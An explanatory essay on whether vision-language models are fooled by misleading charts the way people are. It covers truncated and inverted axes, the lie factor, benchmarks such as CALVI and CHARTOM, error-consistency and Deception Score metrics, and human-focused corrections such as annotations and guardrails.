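# Should vision-language models be protected from deceptive images in the same way as people?

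## Deceptive images and how people and models read a chart

A vision-language model, which some papers call a "multimodal large language model", is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read numbers from charts, describe photographs and operate web pages, often so they don't have to study the image themselves. An image that misleads the model can therefore mislead the person who asked.

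Research on misleading images is much older than vision-language models, and most of it concerns human viewers. Researchers have explained how certain charts fool people and developed warnings and corrections to help them. It is less clear how much of this work applies to models. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on misleading charts and concluded that the protections models need "will, at least in part, differ" from those designed for human readers. An opposing view is that models become harder to deceive as their vision becomes more like human vision, in which case the two kinds of protection might converge. Charts are a good place to start examining this disagreement because the data table behind a chart usually determines the right answer.

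### What makes an image deceptive

A deceptive visual input is an image whose design leads a viewer to a false conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. A misleading chart shows correct data in a way that has this effect. The design choice responsible, such as an axis that does not start at zero, is called a misleader. The term comes from *CALVI* (Ge, Cui and Kay, 2023), which applies it to decisions in building a chart that can lead to conclusions the data do not support.

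A definition of deception that ignores intent suits a discussion of protection better, because the viewer makes the same error whether or not the designer meant to mislead. Ge and colleagues use "deception" only for charts intended to mislead, but many misleading charts are accidents. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) searched the internet for charts reported as misleading, found problems in 1,143 of them and sorted the problems into 74 types. Some of the designers had no good option, because a dataset with age groups of unequal width forces unequal bars, and every flat map of the Earth distorts something.

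A deceptive image pushes viewers towards one particular wrong answer. A blurred or noisy image just has less information in it, so a viewer who gets it wrong is mostly guessing. Ge and colleagues designed their test so that every question about a misleading chart offers at least one wrong answer that looks right to somebody who has missed the misleader, and any other wrong answers are more obviously wrong.

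Careful reading usually protects a viewer from a misleading chart, but not from a forged photograph or a chart of invented data. *ChartAttack* (2026), a study of misleading charts that models generate on request, uses only misleading techniques that leave the data unchanged, so the correct answer stays recoverable. When the figures themselves are false, a viewer who reads every label still ends up believing them. Lo and colleagues point out that nobody can detect dubious data from the image without knowing the context.

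If overlapping points hide part of the data, or the chart shows only a few convenient years, even a careful reader can conclude only that the chart does not give enough information to answer the question. Ge and colleagues found a harder case in pie charts whose slices did not match their printed percentages. They first marked "cannot be inferred" as the right answer, but some participants in their pilot had noticed the conflict and decided to trust either the slices or the numbers.

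Ge and colleagues also argue that whether a chart misleads depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. A line chart with an upside-down vertical axis can badly mislead someone who wants to know the trend, but not someone looking up the value for a single year, because that reader has to check the axis anyway. A viewer's score on misleading charts therefore depends on the questions as well as the charts.

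Misleaders are probably not the main way charts spread false beliefs. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined 9,958 Twitter posts with charts about COVID-19. Violations of design rules were rare, and about as common in neutral posts as in posts that supported misinformation. The posts that supported misinformation tended to attach a false story to a well-drawn chart. Lo and colleagues found design faults throughout their sample because they had collected charts that people had complained about. Still, misleaders are the part of the problem that a better reading of the image can help with, because they are in the image itself.

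### A truncated axis, worked through

If a bar chart shows values of 82 and 86 on a vertical axis that starts at 80, the bars rise 2 and 6 units above the bottom of the chart. The second bar looks three times as tall as the first, although 86 is only about 5% more than 82. Every number on the chart is correct, and anyone who reads the axis can recover both values.

Edward Tufte, in his 1983 book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, proposed a measure of such distortion, the lie factor. It is the size of the effect in the drawing divided by the size of the effect in the data, where the effect is the relative change from one value to the other:

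$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{(6-2)/2}{(86-82)/82} = \frac{200\%}{4.9\%} \approx 41$$

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. For two bars of values *a* and *b* on an axis that starts at *c*, the formula reduces to *a*/(*a* − *c*), here 82/2. It does not include *b*, so the lie factor would be the same if the taller bar stood for 83 or for 100. The lie factor rises as the axis starts closer to the shorter bar's value. Starting the axis at 70 would reduce it to about 7.

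Lo and colleagues note that the lie factor does not cover inverted axes and that it treats legitimate logarithmic scales and map projections as distortions. It misses inverted axes because turning a line chart upside down reverses the direction of each difference but not its size. Lisnic and colleagues describe the lie factor as the gap between the true values and the values a viewer perceives, but the figure of 41 comes from the drawing and the data alone. It does not show how far a particular person or model will misread the chart. A reader who checks the axis can answer correctly at any lie factor, so finding out who is misled requires testing them with questions.

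### Two ways of reading the same chart

Psychological accounts of chart reading commonly distinguish two phases. In the first, which is fast and automatic, the reader takes in lengths, slopes and colours and forms an impression such as "B is far ahead of A". This impression depends partly on learned conventions, such as that a rising line means an increase. In the second phase, the reader deliberately works through the title, labels and axis numbers and refines the impression, sometimes repeating the process several times. On the example chart, the reader's first impression is "three times as much", which they correct to "slightly more" after noticing that the axis starts at 80. Hurried readers may never reach the second phase, and those who do often find the first impression hard to correct.

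A vision-language model gets to its answer by another route. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. In a common design the steps are these:

1. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then mixes information between the vectors, so that each one also reflects its surroundings.
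2. A small network called a projector converts the vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives the converted patches together with the question. As *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes it, the model processes the patches exactly as if they were pieces of text.
4. The language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the patches, the question and the answer so far.

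The amount of detail that survives these steps varies. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, so each remaining vector represents a square 56 pixels wide. If the example chart fills such an image and its axis runs from 80 to 90 over a height of 700 pixels, the bars are 140 and 420 pixels tall, or 2.5 and 7.5 squares. The printed "80" that shows where the axis starts would fit inside one square, so it may contribute to only one or two vectors, while the bars contribute to many.

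Newer commercial models can process images in finer detail. According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 1,024 patches, and a very large one can take up to 30,000. At a less detailed setting, the system shrinks large images first. OpenAI still recommends enlarging small text, and warns that models may struggle with graphs in which colours or line styles vary and with tasks that need precise locations.

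In this design, the language model receives the patches showing the bars and the axis labels together, so there is no fast phase followed by a slow one. The encoder also processes the image before the question comes into play, whereas a person with a question in mind can go back to the axis and look harder. A model may still favour bars over labels, but only experiments can show whether it does. It may also hardly use the image, since a language model can sometimes guess an answer from the wording of the question. For that reason, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each test with a "blind" run on the same text without the image and reports the difference.

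### The main misleaders

Tonglet and colleagues assembled 143 questions about misleading charts and sorted them into 17 kinds of misleader. The seven kinds in the table account for 91 of the questions.

| Misleader | What the design does | What a reader may wrongly conclude | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | The axis starts above zero or skips a stretch in the middle | A small difference is large | 21 |
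| Inverted axis | The axis runs against convention, for example with high values at the bottom | A rise is a fall | 26 |
| Dual axis | Two independent axes with ill-matched scales share one plot | The higher line has the higher value | 8 |
| Area encoding | Values appear as areas, such as circles | The values are smaller than they are | 5 |
| 3D effects | Perspective enlarges whatever is nearer | The slice in front is the biggest | 12 |
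| Inconsistent tick intervals | Equal distances along the axis stand for unequal amounts | Growth was fast where it was slow, or the reverse | 12 |
| Misrepresentation | The shapes do not match the values printed beside them | The shapes show the right proportions | 7 |

The other ten kinds include axis ranges that are too wide or too narrow, categories in a confusing order, selective data and missing indications of uncertainty.

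Ge and colleagues give an example of inconsistent tick intervals. A line shows a country's income per head, and the vertical axis is marked at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, then at 31,000, 32,000 and 33,000. Income rose by about 20,000 dollars between 2000 and 2003 and by only about 6,000 between 2005 and 2008, but the line makes the later growth look faster. The lie factor has a further weakness when charts encode values as areas, because people underestimate a circle's value even when its area is exactly proportional to that value and the lie factor is therefore 1.

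The counts in the table reflect what test-makers chose to include, not how often readers are likely to meet each kind of chart. Inverted axes are the largest group in the table, but Lo and colleagues found only 19 examples among the real charts they labelled. Eleven of those were copies of one notorious chart, which made gun deaths in Florida seem to fall after a 2005 self-defence law when they had risen.

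### The tests

Four collections of charts and questions supply most of the evidence on how people and models compare.

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) measures how well people read ordinary charts, and all the charts in it are well formed. *VLAT* (2017) introduced it as a test for non-expert users. In *Investigation of Visualization Literacy*, Lee describes it as 53 multiple-choice questions covering 12 chart types and 8 tasks.

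Ge and colleagues made CALVI, a test for the general public, because they thought VLAT left out the skill of coping with bad charts, which people need. They tried it out on 497 people. Its question bank has 45 "trick" questions, which combine 11 misleaders with 9 chart types, and 15 normal ones. The topics are fictional, so prior knowledge is of little use. Papers give different totals for the test. *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations* (2025) counts all 60 questions, while *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) counts the 30 that one person answers, 15 trick and 15 normal.

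*CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, is a benchmark for models, although it was calibrated on 68 university students. It has 112 charts in 56 pairs. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a misleading feature. In one pair, the bars show 250 dogs adopted in 2018 and 300 in 2019, and the misleading version starts its axis at 240. The question is how much food the 2019 dogs will eat if the 2018 dogs eat a million bags. The answer is 1.2 million bags for either chart, but someone who compared the bar heights in the misleading one would say six million. CHARTOM also has a second set of questions, about how many human readers each chart will mislead.

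*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset for training and testing models on real charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. It contains no deliberate traps, but many of its questions require arithmetic or several steps of reasoning. People wrote 9,608 of the questions and a language model generated 23,111; 2,500 of the total form the test set. A harder successor, *ChartQAPro* (2025), adds dashboards, infographics and hypothetical questions.

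Tonglet and colleagues built their misleading set from the 45 trick questions of CALVI, the 56 misleading charts of CHARTOM and 42 real charts for which they wrote questions. Their comparison set has 124 questions on sound charts: 15 from CALVI, 56 from CHARTOM and 53 from VLAT. Only the CHARTOM part matches each misleading chart with a sound chart of the same data, so it best isolates the effect of a misleader. In the other parts, some of the gap between the two sets may come from differences in the data or the questions. Bharti and colleagues accept a numerical answer within 10% of the true value and Tonglet and colleagues within 5%, so the same reply to one of the 20 CHARTOM questions with free-text answers can pass in one study and fail in the other.

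## What it would mean to be robust in the same way as people

Tonglet and colleagues make their case for different protections in two sentences, straight after comparing how often each kind of misleader fools people and models. The 2026 version of their paper covers 19 models, all released in 2023 or 2024. Charts that encode values as areas fooled these models far more often than they fooled people, while dual axes fooled people more often. The authors conclude that misleaders work differently on the two, and that this "suggests" a need for partly different protections. With an unstated premise filled in, the argument is:

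1. Different things mislead models and people.
2. A protection works by acting on the cause of the error.
3. So some protections designed for people will not work on models, and models will need others.

The words "at least in part" make this a modest conclusion. It would be true even if only one human protection failed on models and all the others worked for both people and models, so finding one that works for both does not refute it. The paper may contain such a protection. Redrawing, which replaces a chart with a new one drawn from its extracted data in a standard format, helped some of the models, and Tonglet and colleagues say it is in line with earlier efforts to help human readers.

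They give evidence for premise 1 but only assume premise 2, and the conclusion does not follow without premise 2. Suppose inverted axes fool only people, area encoding fools only models, and printing the exact value beside every point and circle fixes both problems. Premise 1 would then hold in its strongest form, but the same protection would work for both people and models.

The printed values can be said to act on a cause, the misleading shapes, but that cause is in the image and the argument needs one in the viewer. Turning an inverted chart the right way up helps anyone who can read ordinary charts, however the inversion fooled them, while a reminder to check the axis helps only viewers who had neglected it and can act on the reminder. Premise 2 therefore supports the conclusion best for warnings, explanations and training, and worst for corrections to the chart itself. Even a correction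 can depend on the viewer if the viewer has to make it. Tonglet and colleagues found that some misleaders also spoil a model's attempt to extract the data for redrawing.

There is another gap between the premises, because the first is about which charts fool a viewer and the second is about why. Connecting them requires assuming that different errors have different causes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue for something close to this, that two systems can be using the same strategy only if they tend to make errors on the same inputs. Premise 1 could also stop being true, and probably would if models' vision came to resemble human vision.

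### Four meanings of "the same way"

"Robust in the same way as people" could mean that a model is as accurate as people, gets the same items wrong, reaches the right answer by the same process, or benefits from the same protections. Small invented cases show how easily a model can match people in one of these senses but not in another.

If one reader gets only the first five charts right on a ten-chart test and another gets only the last five right, both score 50%, but they are never right about the same chart. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) notes that two language models with 50% accuracy may likewise fail on completely different questions.

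Viewers who get exactly the same items wrong must have equal accuracy, but viewers with different accuracy can still find the same items hard. If one viewer fails on three of ten charts and another fails on those three and four more, their errors overlap as much as their scores of 70% and 30% allow.

Shared errors also don't guarantee a shared process. If every misleading chart in a test exaggerates a difference, a person who judges by the height of the bars answers "much larger" each time. So does a model that ignores the image and has learned that questions worded like this usually have dramatic answers. Geirhos and colleagues use the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that sort a list by different steps and always produce the same result. They call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

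Viewers who use the same method don't necessarily make the same errors, because they may receive different information. Two people may both read the axis and then compare the bars, but if one has weak eyesight and misreads small labels, that person will make errors the other doesn't. A model that receives a shrunken copy of a chart could be in the same position.

The same protection can help readers who fail on different charts for different reasons. If one reader never looks at axes and another reads them carefully but cannot tell similar map colours apart, a table of the data helps both. Readers can also make the same mistake but need different protections. Suppose two readers see a chart with values of 82 and 86 on an axis that starts at 80, and both answer "three times as much", one because they were in a hurry and the other because they never learned what the numbers on an axis mean.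 A reminder to check the axis helps only the hurried reader. Even two equally hurried readers will benefit differently from the reminder if it is written in a language that only one of them knows.

Tonglet and colleagues argue that because models and people make different errors, they need different protections. This inference relies on an assumption about the processes behind those errors. It doesn't depend on average accuracy, since a model that did worse than people by the same amount on every kind of chart might just need more of the same help.

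A model's resemblance to people matters here as evidence about which human protections might carry over to it, but resemblance is not itself a goal of protection. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) look for models that make human-like errors because such models could help explain how people reason about charts. But a model with all the human errors would be a poor assistant for someone who relies on it to read charts.

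### Correlating error patterns

Verma and colleagues tested whether models and people struggle with the same items. They gave eight models six chart-reading tests, with 851 items in total, and asked each model every question ten times. A model's error pattern is its success rate on each item, and the human error pattern is the share of participants who got each item right. The researchers then computed the Pearson correlation between each model's pattern and the human one, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect negative one.

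Even a perfect imitation of human behaviour would not reach 1, because the human success rates come from a limited number of people and a different group would have produced slightly different ones. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach given this variability. It takes three steps:

1. Split the participants at random into two halves and compute an error pattern for each.
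2. Correlate the two patterns. Call the result *r*.
3. Correct for the fact that each half contains only half the data, which makes *r* too low. The standard correction, as given in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (2019), is 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

If the halves correlate at 0.8, the ceiling is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. Verma and colleagues repeated the random split many times to see how much the ceiling varies.

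The ceiling rises with the number of human answers per question. It was 0.89 for a sample of ChartQA questions with ten human answers each, and 0.99 for CALVI, which has about 166 human answers for each misleading chart. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore slightly more impressive on the ChartQA sample than on CALVI.

A model's success rates are also noisy, so *From sound to source* (2026), which compares how people and models recognise everyday sounds, sets the ceiling at the geometric mean of the human and model reliabilities. With a human reliability of 0.89 and a perfectly reliable model, that ceiling would be √0.89, or about 0.94. Correlations from different studies are hard to compare without knowing which ceiling each study used.

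Correlation doesn't measure the difference in overall accuracy between people and a model. If people get four charts right 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, and a model gets them right 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the time, the correlation is 1, even though the model is 30 percentage points worse on every chart. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out of their analysis because it does not measure agreement. The sound study reports its correlations alongside the root-mean-squared error, a measure of the typical size of the differences, which would be 30 points in this example.

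The choice of test items can also make a model seem more like people than it is. People do much better on CALVI's normal charts than on its misleading ones. Any model that also does better on the normal charts will show some correlation with people across the whole test, even if different misleaders fool it. Testing whether the same misleaders fool both requires a separate correlation on the misleading items alone.

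Unusable answers also make error patterns harder to interpret. One of the eight models answered in a valid format only 32% of the time. If the researchers count its other answers as wrong, the error pattern partly reflects failures to follow instructions. If they drop those answers, the pattern covers only the items the model answered in a valid format. Verma and colleagues report the results both ways.

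### Error consistency

Correlating success rates compares a model with the average of many people. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa, compares two individual viewers item by item. It measures how much more often than chance they are both right or both wrong.

The correction for chance matters because accurate viewers agree a lot anyway. Two viewers who are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% without having anything in common. For viewers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected agreement and the error consistency κ are

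$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*ₒbₛ is the share of items on which they actually agree. A κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two readers who were right on opposite halves of a test have a κ of −1.

Here is an invented result for a person and a model who both answer questions about 100 misleading charts:

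| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 charts, so the observed agreement is 0.70. The expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Error consistency is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret such a number by supposing that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. If not, κ must be corrected to give that share, which is one third in this example.

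Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can go. The person in the table made 40 errors and the model 30, so the model was right on at least ten of the charts that the person got wrong. Even if the person also got all 30 of the model's errors wrong, κ would be only 0.78. A low κ can therefore reflect a difference in skill as much as a difference in what fools the two viewers.

The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items, far more than the 143 misleading charts Tonglet and colleagues assembled. A study on that set could distinguish strong resemblance from none, but probably couldn't detect a moderate difference between two models.

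A more basic problem for deceptive images is that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as Goel and colleagues point out for language models. For example, if the correct reading of a chart is "slightly more", a person who answers "three times as much" has been misled by the truncated axis, but a model that answers "half as much" has made some other mistake. Goel and colleagues propose a replacement that compares the answers themselves and accounts for how probable the model considered each option. On multiple-choice chart tests, a simpler check is to count how often the person and the model both choose the wrong answer that the misleader suggests.

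### Comparing answers to paired charts

Error patterns show where a viewer fails, but some of those failures would have happened on a well-drawn chart too. Paired charts, which show the same data with and without a misleader, help to separate the failures caused by the misleader from the rest.

In the simplest version, the viewer rates something on both charts, and researchers measure how much the rating changes. Tonglet and colleagues used four pairs from an earlier study of human readers, with ratings from 1 for "a little" to 6 for "a lot". Both charts in a pair show the same data, so they count a model as misled if its two ratings differ. They call the results preliminary, and four pairs is a very small sample. The questions also have no correct answer, so a viewer who rates a tiny difference as 6 on both charts is counted as consistent.

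Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, add a correct answer. They built 800 pairs of charts, each pair with a question that has seven ordered options, and computed the correct option from the data. In one pair, which compares the revenues of two football clubs, the true difference is about 15%, so option 3 is correct. Their Deception Score is the average extra error on the misleading charts:

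$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\right)$$

For each of the *N* pairs, *G* is the correct option, *O* is the model's answer on the original, faithful chart, and *M* is its answer on the misleading one. If *G* = 3, *O* = 4 and *M* = 6, the model is off by one on the faithful chart and by three on the misleading one, so the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2. Contributions range from −6 to +6, and a negative contribution means the model did better on the misleading chart.

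The rating for that pair also changes by 2, but the two measures can disagree. If *G* = 3, *O* = 2 and *M* = 4, the rating again changes by 2, but the Deception Score is 0 because the model was off by one both times. The score doesn't reflect the misleader's upward push on the answer. However, if the task is only to get the right answer, the misleader did no net harm.

A model can also get a low Deception Score because it reads charts badly. A model that picks option 4 for every question scores exactly 0, and a model that is already as wrong as possible on the faithful chart cannot do worse on the misleading one. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in the results, scored 0 on truncated and dual axes, which could mean either that the misleaders didn't affect it or that it couldn't read the charts. Mahbub and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the errors on faithful and misleading charts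 alongside the score. Averaging can also hide effects, since +2 from one pair cancels −2 from another.

An overall Deception Score cannot show whether a model is vulnerable in the same way as people, because two viewers can have the same score and fall for different misleaders. Scoring each misleader separately would give a vulnerability profile, which could be compared directly with a human profile measured on the same pairs. Mahbub and colleagues report scores for each misleader, but only for models.

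### Models that make almost no errors

Comparing error patterns is possible only when there are errors to compare. Verma and colleagues note that newer systems, including Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, solve many complex chart tasks correctly, but that it is still unclear whether they do so in the way people do.

If two viewers are both perfect, the formula for error consistency (κ) divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does, the same value as for two viewers with unrelated errors. κ is little more informative when a model is nearly perfect. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 charts right and a model gets 99. If the model's one error is on a chart that the person also got wrong, κ is 0.03, and if not, it is −0.02. Correlation has the same weakness, because a list of success rates that are all 100% has no variation to correlate.

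Klein and colleagues advise choosing items on which accuracy is about 75%, and not above 90%. Keeping a strong model in that range requires harder charts, but people may be close to guessing on them, so there may be no set of charts that suits both.

The Deception Score still works for such a model, since a score near 0 together with few errors on the faithful charts shows that the misleaders had little effect. Researchers can test whether the same protections help people and a model without measuring how closely the two resemble each other. They can give both the same protection on the same charts and compare how much each improves. But if a model already gets 99 of 100 charts right, the protection can correct only one error.

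## How misleading charts work on people, and what protects them

Most experiments on how misleading charts affect people use a truncated axis, which is one that doesn't start at zero. Truncation leaves every number on the chart correct, so researchers usually ask people for an impression, such as how big the difference between two bars looks. The truncation effect is how much bigger the difference looks than it would if the axis started at zero.

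Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, found that truncated graphs misled 83.5% of participants across five studies. The effect persisted after the researchers had taught participants about it. Graph literacy, the ability to read ordinary charts, did not predict how strongly a person was misled. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were susceptible too. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant when they had no warning about truncated axes, so their training may have helped them little more than a warning helps other people.

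### Reading the numbers correctly is not enough

The simplest explanation would be that people overlook the axis. *Truncating the Y-Axis*, by Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, reports three relevant online experiments, with 40, 32 and 25 people. Participants rated on a five-point scale how different the values in a chart were or how quickly they were changing. In the first experiment, the axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%. Starting it at 25% instead of 0% raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting it at 50% raised the rating further. The effect was as large in line charts as in bar charts, although many design guides object to truncation only in bar charts.

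Many of these participants knew about truncation. In the first experiment, 78% correctly answered a test question about a truncated axis, and 45% mentioned the altered axes in their written comments.

In the third experiment, participants had to type in the values of the first and last bars before they rated the change. If the effect came from overlooking the axis, this step should have removed it. Participants reported the values accurately, but truncation still raised their ratings. The sample of 25 was small, but each person rated charts at every level of truncation, so the result comes from comparing each person's own ratings.

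Someone could therefore read 82 and 86 correctly from a chart whose axis starts at 80 and still feel that the second value is much larger. The slow phase of chart reading can produce the right numbers without correcting the impression formed in the fast phase. On a test of reading values alone, this reader would appear unaffected.

Such an impression may not always be a mistake. Correll and colleagues argue that no general rule determines how big a difference ought to look. One of their examples is a chart of average global temperature that *National Review* magazine tweeted in 2015. Its axis ran from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, which flattened more than a century of warming into an almost straight line. Starting an axis at zero can hide an important change in the same way, so a protection that always started axes at zero would make some charts worse.

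### Before the chart: teaching

Other researchers report more success than Yang and colleagues in teaching people to resist misleading charts. *Digitally Training Graph Viewers against Misleading Bar Charts* describes a course of a few dozen misleading bar charts, each with guidance on why it misleads. The researchers used neural networks and models of human cognition to choose the charts that would teach the most. After the course, viewers were less easily fooled by similar charts.

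Lo, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Change My Design*, collected 360 web documents that explain what is wrong with particular charts. About 94% used text and 55% used some visual aid, most often a corrected version of the chart. The researchers then tested five ways of explaining on 125 people, including an interactive one that let readers change a chart's settings and see the effect. Participants became better at identifying deceptive charts, and no method did significantly better than the others. With so few people per method, however, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

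These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' because the tests measured different things. Lo and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a misleading chart, while Yang and colleagues measured how large a difference looked to them. A reader can learn to spot a truncated axis and still see an exaggerated difference. Teaching probably helps most when readers act on what they recognise, for example by not sharing the chart or by working out the true ratio.

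### On the chart: axis marks and annotations

Designers sometimes mark a truncated axis with a visible break so that readers notice it. In their second experiment, Correll and colleagues compared ordinary truncated bar charts with two marked designs. One had a break in both the axis and the bars, and the other used a colour gradient to suggest that the bars continued below the visible range. Neither design significantly reduced the exaggeration. The overall comparison between designs was very close to significance (F = 3.1, p ≈ 0.05), so an experiment with only 32 people cannot rule out a small difference, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

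Annotations can tell the reader more than a break in the axis does. In 2022, Fan and colleagues published a tool that checks line charts for a truncated axis, an inverted axis and a misleading ratio of width to height. As Biselli, Hartwig and colleagues (2025), in *ChartChecker*, describe it, the tool works in three steps:

1. It extracts the data from an image of the chart, with some help from the user.
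2. It checks the chart against the three rules.
3. It redraws the chart with the misleading features pointed out, and also displays a corrected version.

The reader then doesn't have to imagine the chart on a better axis, as they would have to with a break in the axis.

### On the chart: added context

Marking the axis can't help when a chart leaves out data that readers need for comparison, such as how other stocks did. In *Visualization Guardrails*, Lisnic, Cutler and colleagues (2025) propose that websites where people make charts from public data should add this context automatically. Their guardrails are extra data, such as lines for other countries in the same region, shown on or beside a chart to expose a misleading selection.

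They first asked 130 people to make misleading charts with and without guardrails. One guardrail, a set of small charts beside the main one, made this easier. Participants needed 21 clicks instead of 32, because they could see at a glance which data suited their purpose. Context drawn on the main chart hindered them more, but some changed their argument to fit it. One participant, who had to promote airline stocks with average returns, presented them as the most predictable choice.

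The researchers then showed these charts to 160 other people, who had to make a decision about money. In one scenario, the charts made the risk from a virus look smaller, and participants chose how much health insurance to buy, up to $100. They spent $63 on average when the chart had comparison lines and $45 when it had no guardrail. The other three scenarios produced no significant effects, perhaps partly because 38% of participants had not noticed the guardrails and another 23% had not understood them.

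A third experiment, with 675 people and no captions, showed more clearly how much people's judgments of a misleading chart depend on noticing and understanding the relevant information. Participants judged whether a chart supported the claim that a certain stock had the highest return. The chart left out the stocks that had done better. In one version, the promoted stock was below a line showing the average of all the stocks. Of the 15 people who rejected the claim, 13 mentioned the average line in their explanations. Of the 31 who accepted it, nine mentioned the line, but none used it in their reasoning.

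In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) examined which comparison lines to add to a chart. They analysed the answers of 487 people in a preregistered study, with hypotheses and analysis set out in advance. Each chart highlighted a stock or a country's COVID-19 record that was somewhat worse than average, under a caption that called it one of the best. Participants estimated where it ranked among all the stocks or countries, from 0 to 100. Adding five comparison lines reduced the average error by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and 3.25 points for stocks.

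Lines that represented the whole range of the data improved the estimates, but lines for similar countries made them worse than no lines at all. A country's neighbours may all have done unusually well or badly, so they are a poor guide to how it compares with the rest of the world.

Comparison lines also raised trust in the chart by about half a point on a seven-point scale, even though the captions were misleading. Randomly chosen lines raised trust about as much as carefully chosen ones, and Nadib and colleagues warn that the lines can be a "false friend". Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a guardrail protects anyone. The estimates are better evidence, but they improved only slightly.

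### After the chart: corrections

In January 2022, a Dutch team compared four ways of correcting a truncated bar chart in a preregistered experiment with 441 American adults. Each chart had two bars whose values differed by 10% to 20%. Participants rated the difference on a sliding scale from 0 ("very small") to 100 ("very big"). For each dataset, half of them saw a truncated chart and half an accurate one. The experiment had four stages:

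1. Participants rated four truncated and four accurate charts.
2. They rated corrected versions of the four truncated charts. Each person received only one type of correction.
3. They rated four new truncated charts and four new accurate ones, without corrections.
4. A week later, 400 of them rated the original eight charts and eight further new ones, again without corrections.

One type of correction showed an accurate version of the chart, to replace the false first impression. The other three, a visual cue, a text cue, and a written warning about biased communication and possible deceit, were meant to start or improve the slower phase of reading. Both cues were designed to activate participants' knowledge of how to read charts.

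The table gives the results for all four corrections together. For new charts, the team calculated how far each person's rating of a truncated chart was above the median rating that other participants gave the accurate version. The last column shows each average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| What participants rated | Result | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|
| The same charts, with a correction | 12 points lower than before | 0.6 |
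| The same truncated charts a week later | 6 points lower than before | 0.3 |
| New truncated charts, straight after the corrections | Exaggeration fell from 32 to 28 points | 0.2 |
| New truncated charts a week later | Exaggeration fell from 32 to 28 points | 0.2 |

The accurate version worked significantly better than the other three corrections while participants were looking at it. This is partly a result of the design, since these participants were looking at a chart without the misleader. A week later, when everyone saw the truncated charts again, the four corrections did not differ significantly. The text cue helped most with new charts immediately afterwards, but this advantage had also disappeared after a week.

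The benefit carried over slightly to new charts, where the exaggeration fell from 32 points to 28. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the truncation effect persists after people are taught about it.

Every group in the experiment received a correction, so some of the change may have come from practice with the scale. Participants also gave lower ratings to accurate charts after the corrections. The team thinks this is because corrections make people more cautious in general, which would also lead them to underrate some real differences. Practice and caution could each account for part of the 12-point and 6-point drops. The figures for new charts are less affected by this problem, because they compare truncated charts with accurate ones that other people rated at the same stage.

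ChartChecker, a browser extension by Biselli and colleagues, lets readers right-click on a chart to see the original, a recommended accurate version and a list of the original's faults, each with a short explanation. It also applies Fan and colleagues' approach to bar charts and adds four faults to the original three: multiple axes, non-linear scales, uneven tick intervals and missing labels.

Fifteen people thought aloud while using ChartChecker on seven charts, two of which weren't misleading. The researchers counted 50 cases in which understanding improved, 15 in which it stayed the same and 8 in which it got worse. When it got worse, the reason was usually that the tool's new chart had lost information, such as a title. One participant preferred an original chart because it showed monthly price changes more clearly, which supports Correll and colleagues' point that the usual rules of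 chart design don't suit every purpose.

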